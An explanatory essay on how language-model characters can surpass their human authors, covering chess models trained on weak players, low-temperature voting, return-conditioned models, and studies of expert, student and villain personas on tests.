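Suppose the plot of a village mystery depends on five facts. The heroine must know when the tide turns in the harbour, how the church organ gets its wind, what a phrase in a medieval will means, which orchid flowers in November, and how an old railway signal fails. The author is an organist who looks nothing up. She is right 90% of the time about organs and 20% of the time about everything else. If her errors are independent, the probability that all five facts are right is

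0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00144, or about 0.14%.

That is roughly one draft in 700. A model that is right 90% of the time on each line gets all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model halfway between them, right 55% of the time on each line, gets all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If that model kept the organist's 90% on the organ and was right 55% of the time on the other four lines, it would get all five right about 8% of the time.

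A faithful imitator of this author gets 0.14%. A novel usually has one author, whose gaps in knowledge stay the same throughout the book. An accurate paragraph about the organ suggests that the author is an organist, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy about orchids. Uncertainty about which kind of specialist it is imitating doesn't help the model. An organist, a botanist and a lawyer are each strong in one field and weak in the other four, so an imitator of any of them gets 0.14%, and the average is also 0.14%.

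The 59% model imitates the organist unfaithfully. It writes the line about the tide as people who know about tides would, and the line about the will as a legal historian would, although both lines are supposed to come from one organist. The halfway model can be thought of as making this mistake on half of the lines, at random. How the mistakes are distributed across stories also matters. A model that imitated the organist faithfully in half of its stories and ignored her in the other half would get all five facts right about 30% of the time, although its accuracy on the four facts outside her field would still average 55%.

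Real novelists look things up, which narrows the gap. If research made our author right 80% of the time on every fact, she would get all five right in about 33% of her drafts. A model that faithfully imitated her finished books would have to match this rate without a library, so its heroine's accuracy would come from the model's own knowledge. The 0.14% figure therefore describes an author who does no research, and the 59% model has a much smaller advantage over one who does.

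The calculation suggests why a character can more easily surpass its human author in breadth than in depth. Raising the heroine's chance of being right from 20% to 90% in each of four fields makes her about 410 times as likely to get everything right. Raising it from 90% to 100% on organs makes her only 1.1 times as likely. The model can gain this breadth without discovering anything, as long as it doesn't reproduce the author's ignorance. People who know about tides, wills, orchids and signals have already written the facts down, and the model learned them from those texts.

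Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" for a related reason. Its task is to model the writing of all humanity, which doesn't suit a single human mind. He compared this to recommending products to a hundred million customers. Amazon's software would beat any person at that, but a person who studied one customer closely would probably make better recommendations for that customer. He also thought humanity as a whole would do better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person in depth.

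Depth requires more than the text contains. If a problem needs a step that no writer in any field has taken, every rₐ in the formula is close to zero, and no mixture of writers makes the answer likely. The model can do a little better by smoothing out individual slips, much as a majority vote among authors would, and chess is a good way to measure how much. To improve further, it has to extrapolate. Sutskever sees the same contrast between today's models and people. He told Patel that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and would not make the mistakes that models make.

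As the cipher in Basque showed, the line between breadth and depth is not always sharp. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports that the mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson distinguishes three ways an AI system might solve an open problem in mathematics. It might grind out an enormous proof, connect ideas from different subfields, or construct a new theory. The newsletter gives the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, as a case of connecting, because the system applied an idea from another subfield. This goes further than the village mystery, because the system had to find the useful idea itself, whereas the plot had already picked out the five facts the heroine needed. Post-training may also have contributed, so the result is weak evidence about imitation alone.

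## Chess models trained on weak players

Nobody knows exactly how good a thriller writer is at breaking ciphers, so it is hard to say when her detective has outdone her. Chess skill is easier to measure, because online chess servers rate every player on results against other rated players, and a strong chess program can estimate how much any move helps or hurts. Games are also recorded as text, in a standard notation that lists the moves, so a language model can learn from them in the usual way. A researcher can train a model only on the games of weak players and then measure whether it plays better than all of them.

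Ratings also make it easy to interpret how large a difference in skill is. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this experiment with games from Lichess, a free chess server. They started with about a billion games played between January and October 2023 and made three training sets, which excluded players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a network on each set with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. They named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500 after the rating caps.

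The models learned to predict each game one character at a time, from strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They received no ratings, no rules and no picture of the board. During play, the software showed the model the moves so far and took its continuation as the next move. If five attempts produced no legal move, the model lost the game.

To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three strength settings. They had already estimated the settings' Lichess ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having Stockfish play several hundred games against bots with known ratings. They repeated the test at sampling temperatures from 0.001, where the model almost always picks its most likely continuation, to 1.5, where it plays more randomly than it learned to.

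At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and ChessFormer 1300 reached about 1500. Each cap is the maximum player rating in the training data, so both models had passed even the strongest players they were trained on. A player rated 1450 would score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

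Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's weakest setting. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to compare the chances of winning. The low-temperature move had a better chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but most of that gain came from a small number of positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

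Their explanation is that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder at a critical moment. If players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is very common, and the good move is the most common choice. The model learns how common each move is, and a low temperature makes it play the most common one.

This only works if the players' mistakes vary, and Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because the mistakes in its training games didn't vary enough. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety in games capped at 1000 and the least in games capped at 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random errors.

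Their measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique, and it compares only three data sets. All three models may instead have stopped near 1500 because a network of this size can do no better when it has to work out the board from a list of moves. In that case, the model's own ability limited ChessFormer 1500, rather than the lack of variety in its data. Training the same network on players rated up to 2000 would help decide between these explanations. If it still stopped near 1500, the network would be the more likely cause.

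Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of ordinary language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on a reading comprehension test, and the models' scores improved. This does not show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because nobody knows how well those people would have done on the test.

### Why an average cannot beat the best author but a vote can

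Zhang and colleagues call the people who produced the training data "experts", however weak they are. A model achieves what they call transcendence if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Here f̂ is the trained model, f₁ to fₖ are the experts, and R is the average reward on a test, such as the chance of winning or the share of questions answered correctly. The model has to score higher than the best expert, not just the average one.

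Their Proposition 1 states that plain imitation never does this. With unlimited data, a perfect learner ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Its reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's reward. If a character's words come from this average of the experts at temperature 1, the character will do no better on the test than the best author.

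Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities before the software draws from them. If an answer has probability pᵢ, its new probability at temperature τ is

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the answers that were already more probable. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable answer approaches one. A perfect imitator's probability for an answer is the share of its experts who would give it, so choosing the most probable answer amounts to holding a vote among them. By Proposition 2, the model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the winner of this vote does.

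Proposition 3 concerns a model trained on just one expert, who gives a random answer some fraction of the time and the best answer otherwise. At a low temperature, the model will outperform the expert, because no random error is as common as the right answer. A novelist who knows her subject but makes careless errors is in roughly the expert's position.

In a hypothetical example, many authors each answer 40% of a set of puzzles correctly, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten alternatives, so each wrong answer has a probability of 6%. A model that reproduces this distribution is also right 40% of the time at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them all to sum to 1. The right answer's share becomes 0.4² = 0.16 and the ten wrong answers' combined share becomes 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so the model is right 0.16 / 0.196 of the time, or about 82%.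 Near temperature 0 it is always right, although no author was right more than 40% of the time.

The result depends on the errors being scattered. If 45% of the authors gave the same wrong answer because they had all seen it in films, 40% were right, and the remaining 15% were scattered over ten other answers, the most common answer would be wrong.

| Temperature | Right, scattered errors | Right, shared false belief | Film answer, shared false belief |
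|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0.5, the right answer becomes slightly more likely, because it and the film answer both gain probability from the scattered answers. At lower temperatures, the right answer loses probability to the film answer, and near temperature 0 the model is wrong every time.

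### What this means for fictional characters

Fiction writers often make the same errors. In hospital dramas, doctors often shock a patient whose heart monitor shows a flat line, although a defibrillator does not restart a heart with no electrical activity. Writers copy the scene from one another, and audiences have come to expect it. If most such scenes in the training text include the shock, lowering the temperature makes the model's fictional doctor repeat the error more consistently. A lower temperature helps more with details that each writer gets wrong in a different way, such as a date or a sum.

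Lowering the temperature can also make a character more skilled than faithful imitation would. The detective in the earlier example is right in only one scene out of twenty, even when the model can break the cipher, because his authors are right only that often. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the correct phrase rises from 5% to over 99.9%, because each of the million wrong phrases started with a probability of only about one in a million. This makes the detective nearly as good as the model. If the model cannot break the cipher, a low temperature doesn't help him, since the right phrase is no more probable than the wrong ones.

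In practice the gain would be less reliable, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time rather than to the whole answer. If the correct plaintext begins with "ship" and a tenth of the wrong phrases begin with "the", the model gives "the" a probability of about 9.5% and "ship" about 5%. Near temperature 0 it writes "the", which rules out the correct answer. This matters less in chess, where a move is only a few characters long.

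### Mistakes that chess players share

Chess players share some mistakes too, and models trained on their games reproduce them. The clearest evidence comes from Maia, a family of chess programs trained to predict human moves. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine versions, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. Like ChessFormer 1000 and 1300, each version plays above the level of the players it learned from. Maia's makers compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That version's Lichess profile lists a rating of 1582, although ratings from different time limits are not strictly comparable.

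The committee still blunders when most of its members would choose the same bad move. Anderson and colleagues report that when a human makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen undefended, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. In one position they show, the models predict that players will keep choosing a tempting wrong move until they reach a rating of about 1500.

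*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia for biases that earlier research had documented in human players, and found most but not all of them. People tend to overlook moves along the edge of the board, for example, and Maia suggested such moves less often than Leela, a much stronger program that learned by playing itself. Maia showed no special reluctance to move pieces backwards, however.

In a public chess game in 2025, a shared mistake nearly won a real vote. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* describes how a crowd on Chess.com voted on each of its moves against the world's top-ranked player. On move five, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. The crowd went on to draw the game, which is impressive for a group made up mostly of amateurs. But the draw isn't clean evidence for voting, because the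 players also had five strong coaches and a forum with more than 30,000 comments.

Adding voters does not solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem about voters whose errors are independent apart from the effect of something they all share, such as their training or a blind spot. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches a floor, which is the probability that the shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also shows that if γ measures how strongly the votes are correlated, the vote share of a group of any size is no steadier than that of 1/γ independent voters, or ten voters when γ is 0.1.

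Majority voting among language models can show the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Authors who write about what they know

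Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have written the answer to any question. Zhang and colleagues point out that if this assumption doesn't hold, a model might beat its best expert without lowering the temperature. The assumption is false for most text. For example, lawyers write more about law than codebreakers do.

If a lawyer and a codebreaker are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% in the other's, each scores 55% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If each had written half of the text in both fields, a perfect imitator would also score 55%. But if each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator would be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time in both. It does no better on any single question than the person who knows that field, but it outscores both people on the whole test because it usually imitates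 the right one.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. For two authors a and b, they prove that selection can work only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an author does on a question, g is the chance that this author wrote the text about it, and E is the average over the test. In other words, whoever knows more about a question must tend to write more about it. The heroine of the village mystery gains her breadth this way when the model takes her line about the tide from people who write about tides.

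To test these ideas, the researchers built a fictional world out of thousands of invented facts, so that none of them could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and a small language model, GPT-2, was trained on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

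To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert a different 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the model scored almost perfectly, and it did better the more the experts kept to subjects they knew.

These are large gains, but in each case at least one expert already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not have devised. They describe the effect as denoising errors, not new abstract reasoning. ChessFormer 1000 plays well above the level of the players it learned from, but its moves are ones that such players often find.

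Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knows the birthplace and only another knows the capital. They trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on the separate facts and 80,000 combined questions that individual experts could answer. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for guessing strategies that rely on which names tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

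Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised the score to over 60%. A fictional detective gets the same advantage from working through the alphabet aloud. Abreu and colleagues explain that writing out the middle step turns the problem back into one of selecting the right expert, since for each half some expert knew the answer. Combining known facts is a modest form of new knowledge, and they note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

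### Asking for more than anyone showed

A vote among weak authors uses no information about how good they are. If the training data includes that information, a user can ask directly for a better performance, much as the thief in *Heist* asked himself what a smarter man would do. If a chess model learned from games labelled with the players' ratings, a user could prompt it with a rating higher than any in those games.

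The closest well-studied case comes from reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings of agents playing games and controlling simulated robots. Before each action, the recording gave the return, which is the total reward the agent went on to collect. The model therefore learned which actions tend to precede high or low returns. To get a good performance, the user enters a high return and the model predicts actions to match. Tom Shlomi's idea of a chess record that names the winner before the moves works the same way.

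Asking for a high return can produce large improvements. In one task, an agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Acting at random succeeded about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. But a second model that only imitated the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the original method scored 56.1 on average, against 56.7 for imitating the best tenth of the data. In these cases, the request seems to work mainly by picking out good examples already in the data. When data was scarce, as in tests on Atari video games, the model often did much better than plain imitation of the best examples, so it also learned something from the worse ones.

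Asking a model to do better than its best training example is less reliable. Chen and colleagues found that in some games, such as Seaquest, their model could beat the highest score in its data when asked, and concluded that it is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But its overall score in Seaquest was 2.5, on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional gamer is 100. Improving on very weak play is much easier than improving on the best play anyone has shown, so this is weak evidence that a model could extrapolate to a superhuman character.

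Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when such requests should succeed. Their analysis shows that the model reweights what the demonstrators did:

π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is how often the demonstrators took action a in situation s, and the fraction is how much more common the requested return g was after that action than in general. If no demonstrator ever reached g, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned from lower returns.

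They also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the request. The average shortfall is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where α is the share of the data that achieved the requested return, H is the number of steps, and ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected outcome. Nothing is guaranteed for a request above the data, because α is then zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it similarly, describing a request far above the observed returns as one for extrapolation, which the training objective does not constrain.

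Luck causes trouble even when the requested return occurs in the data. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, while another rarely gives exactly 1 and otherwise gives nothing. Suppose the safe action gives 0.99 and the gamble succeeds one time in a hundred. A model asked for a return of 1 will always gamble, because only the gamble produced 1 in the data, and its average reward will be 0.01. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) makes this its central objection to such methods. In fiction, a request for the most brilliant detective could similarly favour detectives whose wild guesses happened to be right.

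A model may also fail to combine partial successes. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a two-step problem in which every recorded attempt scored 1, but the right first move from one attempt followed by the right second move from another would score 2. Under the paper's account of how a model handles unfamiliar requests, a model asked for 2 acts as if asked for 1 and chooses its first move at random. This matters for a fictional genius, whose feats would often combine steps that different people had taken separately. Results were better on the combined questions about the invented world, but there the training included many examples of how to combine facts.

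*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) compared several descendants of the Decision Transformer and found that the requested return had only a marginal influence on their decisions. It proposes extra training to make the models' behaviour follow the request.

Chess models with rating labels have a mixed record, even within the range of their data. *ChessGPT* (2023) gave a language model the players' ratings along with the moves, and found that the model used them less well than its makers had hoped. The makers of Allie, a later chess model, put the label in a more useful form. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes how Allie learns one internal code for weak play, anchored at a rating of 500, and another for strong play, anchored at 3000. For a rating k, it blends them:

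e = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A requested rating of 1750 gives an equal mixture of the two codes. The formula also accepts 3500, for which γ is −0.2, so the model would receive 1.2 times the strong code minus 0.2 times the weak one. But the network was not trained on any game with such an input.

A clear test would be to train a chess model on games by players rated below 1000, labelled by rating, then prompt it to play at 2000 and compare its results with those of the same model at a low temperature. No such experiment seems to have been published. For language models, the equivalent of the rating label is a persona prompt, such as "you are a world-class physicist", and many experiments have tested these prompts.

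## Test scores of models playing experts, novices and villains

To test whether playing a brilliant physicist makes a model better at physics, researchers usually give it the same questions with and without the persona and compare the scores. Early studies often left out the baseline run without a persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some had no baseline. The papers without one include a 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues, which later papers still cite as evidence that expert roles help. If a study compares an expert only with other personas, the expert may score higher just because the other personas made the model worse.

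### Experts on questions with known answers

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the full comparison on nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It covered 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics in 27 tasks. Some personas were the same for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". For others, a separate model generated a suitable expert for each question at one of three levels of specialisation, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

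Playing an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most. Playing experts at the middle level of specialisation improved its accuracy on 37% of the tasks, and playing experts chosen for individual questions did not significantly reduce it on any task. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks when it played the narrowest specialists, and better on half as many.

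Each step towards a narrower specialism raised scores by about 0.8 percentage points on average. Even this small gain may not come from playing an expert, because the model that chose the specialist had already seen the question. A role such as "an expert in Minoan civilisation" therefore also gives the model being tested the question's topic. On most tasks, playing an expert in an unrelated field worked about as well as playing one in the relevant field.

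Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested personas that should make no difference, such as a first name or a favourite colour. The worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. The researchers reported only the worst result from each set of twelve names or six colours, so a typical name lowers accuracy less. Still, the finding makes it hard to attribute a change of a few points to expertise when a model plays an expert.

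Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but when it played a mathematician, it added 3 and 6 to get "9 outcomes" and got the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest, without testing this directly, that a persona may push the model towards following instructions, which it learned in post-training, and away from recalling facts, which it learned in pretraining.

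Hu and colleagues had another language model mark answers to open-ended questions out of ten. Expert personas raised the average mark in five of eight categories, including science and technology (+0.60) and extracting information from a text (+0.65). They lowered it in coding (−0.65), the humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). The researchers think the science persona gains marks by structuring the answer more as the marker expects, without adding facts.

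Two of the models Hu and colleagues tested had been trained on long worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Every persona, whatever its profession, raised these two models' scores in reasoning, coding and science. The researchers conclude that the extra text in the prompt helped by leading the models to reason for longer, and that the persona's expertise did not matter.

In a December 2025 Wharton School report subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy", Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested six models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Expert personas did not reliably raise scores, and personas of a layperson, a young child and a toddler often lowered them.

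None of these experiments cast the model as a famous fictional genius. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks that do use named characters, such as RoleLLM and CharacterEval, mainly check whether a model behaves consistently with its character. A model could keep up Sherlock Holmes's manner perfectly without solving a case. A better test would give the model new puzzles under four prompts: no persona, "an expert detective", "Sherlock Holmes", and an equally long description of someone with no relevant skill. The last prompt would show how much of any change comes from simply adding text.

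### Two explanations for the flat scores

Expert personas may add little for two reasons, and both could be true of the same model. The default assistant may already perform at the model's limit, which no character can exceed. Or developers may have already trained the assistant to answer like an expert, so asking it to play one changes almost nothing. If only the second reason applies, a model without that training should gain from an expert persona, and other kinds of prompt might still improve on the default.

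*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the default assistant is close to an expert. The researchers had three models answer the same questions in 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a line from ghosts and bards at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was about 3% of the way in from the professional end. When a prompt told the models to be a researcher or a lawyer, they typically took on the role while still calling themselves language models. However, many of the questions were about attitudes, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, so two roles can look alike on this measure and still differ in how often they answer correctly.

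Weak models help separate the two explanations because their default scores leave room for improvement. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four sets of exam questions and told them to answer as a weak, average or strong student. The oldest and smallest models gained almost nothing from playing a strong student. Llama2-7B correctly answered 23.0% of the mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, by default and 22.2% as a strong student. The model's own ability is the likely limit here, since telling it to answer as a strong student did not raise its score.

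GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the same questions rose from 72.7% to 76.2% when it played a strong student and to 75.0% when it played a weak one. Most of the gain from playing a strong student therefore had nothing to do with the student's ability.

The old anecdote about asking a model how a super-smart AI would answer fits the idea that models' default answers have since improved, because post-training now does much of what that prompt did. To test this, researchers could give the same expert persona to a base model and to the chatbot that developers made from it. If only the base model improved, that would mean post-training had already supplied what the persona offers.

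### Characters who should know less

If the character set the limit on a model's answers, a model playing a child should score far below one playing an expert. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) could compare models with real children, using 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 gave to 750 reading questions. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and added that the student might not always be correct.

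The real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right. Playing fifth-graders, GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%. The spread of the pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing, which averaged 37.8%, than to that of any of the six models. Writing the instructions in Norwegian did not make the models' scores match the pupils'.

Li and colleagues found the same on harder exams. GPT-5 scored 93.9% on questions from the United States medical licensing exam when told to play a weak student, compared with 94.6% by default. Across their models, playing a weak or a strong student typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their prompts said little about what a weak student is like because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the idea.

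More explicit prompts have a larger effect. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used 100 school mathematics problems and ran each test three times. In early trials, the model had given identical answers whether a one-sentence prompt described the student as above or below average. So they wrote a detailed portrait of a weak student who counts on his fingers and second-guesses himself, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In another version, the model also had to check whether its answer suited the student and then revise it.

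| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

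The strong student did about as well as the default in every case. The test was too easy to show a gain for the models that already scored above 96%. Llama3.1-8B had room to improve, but it gained three points, which is three questions out of a hundred.

The weak student's results vary much more. Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most models lost less than five points from the portrait alone, but in their table four of the seven lost more than 12. OpenAI o1, a model trained to reason at length, lost nothing. It wrote like a confused and hesitant student but still reached the right answers, so in the terms used for fiction, its claimed ability fell while its exhibited ability stayed the same.

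Claude-3.5 is the clearest case of a model that could play a weak student but did not at first. Its student got 74% right, then 27% after the prompt asked for a revision. Li and colleagues explain their own results by saying that capable models "cannot unsee" correct answers, but Claude's drop suggests that some models can give wrong answers when pressed to.

The word "easy" therefore overstates how readily a persona lowers a score, but lowering a score is still different from raising one. A model can get any question wrong, but it can reliably get hard questions right only if it can solve them. So a rise under an expert persona would be good evidence that the default had left some ability unused, whereas a fall under a toddler persona shows nothing about what the model can do. If the model's own ability limits all its characters, scores should fall below the default in many circumstances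 and rise above it only when the default is below that limit. The results in this section mostly follow that pattern.

The pupils' results also suggest that a chatbot's character does not stay at the level of the person it imitates. A novelist can write a ten-year-old by leaving out what the child wouldn't know, but a chatbot by default tends to include it. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) had already tried telling models that a persona's reasoning should be "limited to what {persona} knows". *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the failure to stay within a character's knowledge "competence leakage", and points out that developers train general-purpose models to be accurate.

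Balog and Bakken brought several models' scores closer to the children's by limiting the information the models could use. Their program has the model pick a restricted number of statements from the text, then answer from those alone. Telling the model to act like a child had not been enough, so the software around it set the child's limit.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

A character in a long story has to do things that a multiple-choice test does not measure. The test includes the right answer among the options and requires one decision at a time. A detective must decide which question to ask, think of the possible answers, and act in chapter nine on a clue from chapter two.

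Small differences also compound over many steps. Suppose a criminal's plan has 50 steps that must all work, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. The plan then works about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If an expert persona raised the success rate for each step to 97%, the plan would work about 22% of the time. A two-point difference could easily be lost in the noise of the tests above, yet it would nearly triple the number of successful plans. The calculation assumes that the character can't notice and repair mistakes, though a good planner often can.

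Ji and colleagues came closer to this kind of work in a test of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a copy of each without the role. They continued both versions for three to five turns with a simulated user, and another model marked the answers to both against the same checklist.

Personas raised most models' scores for depth of expert content. GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 percentage points, Gemini 3 Flash 10.5, and four Qwen3.5 models between 18 and 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not gain. Longer answers did not account for the overall improvement, and three human annotators largely agreed with the depth scores.

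In one request, Ji and colleagues asked the model for a method, with code, to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. By default, it described a generic sequence of prediction steps. When they added "as a data scientist", it suggested ways to handle rare cases and warned that the usual aggressive treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. If the advice is right, the model already had this knowledge but didn't use it without those words. Multiple-choice scores would not have shown this difference, because the answer options would have mentioned fluids either way.

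But deeper answers are not necessarily more correct. Ji and colleagues also had the accuracy of the claims marked, and whether the persona seemed to raise or lower accuracy depended on which model did the marking. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small overall differences, with the best results for personas in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. It warns that models used as markers may favour long answers and professional vocabulary. Some of the apparent expertise may therefore be a convincing performance.

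Ji and colleagues also found two problems that matter for a character with a plan. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words. The models also tended to support their expertise with details that nothing in the conversation justified. Of 321 such failures by one model, about a third were unsupported statistics and about a quarter were names of people, places or institutions. Across the four Qwen3.5 models, the score for avoiding such details fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and never fully recovered. A reader may enjoy a mastermind who quotes invented figures, but a plan that relies on them would fail outside the story.

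### How well models play villains

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a villain is usually none of these. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training makes chatbots' villains less convincing. It used 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists; and villains such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon.

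Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A second model then listed the places where the performance did not fit the character, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity, Dₘ is the severity of the worst inconsistency, and T is how many times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer part has more chances to go wrong.

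The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed characters and the egoists, which suggests that models start to have difficulty when a character is selfish, even if the character isn't malicious.

In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve, a master manipulator, tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king named Erawan. In the version by glm-4.6, which scored highest on villains, the two probe each other with smiles and hints. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls the king an "arrogant fool" and gives away the location of a key, while Erawan makes threats and reveals a family secret.

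These scores measure how well a model's performance fits the character, and cunning is only part of that. Joffrey is impulsive and childish, so a model can play him well without devising a clever scheme. Maeve should be devious, but the marker checks whether her lines sound devious, so a model can score highly even if those lines would not have got her into the tower.

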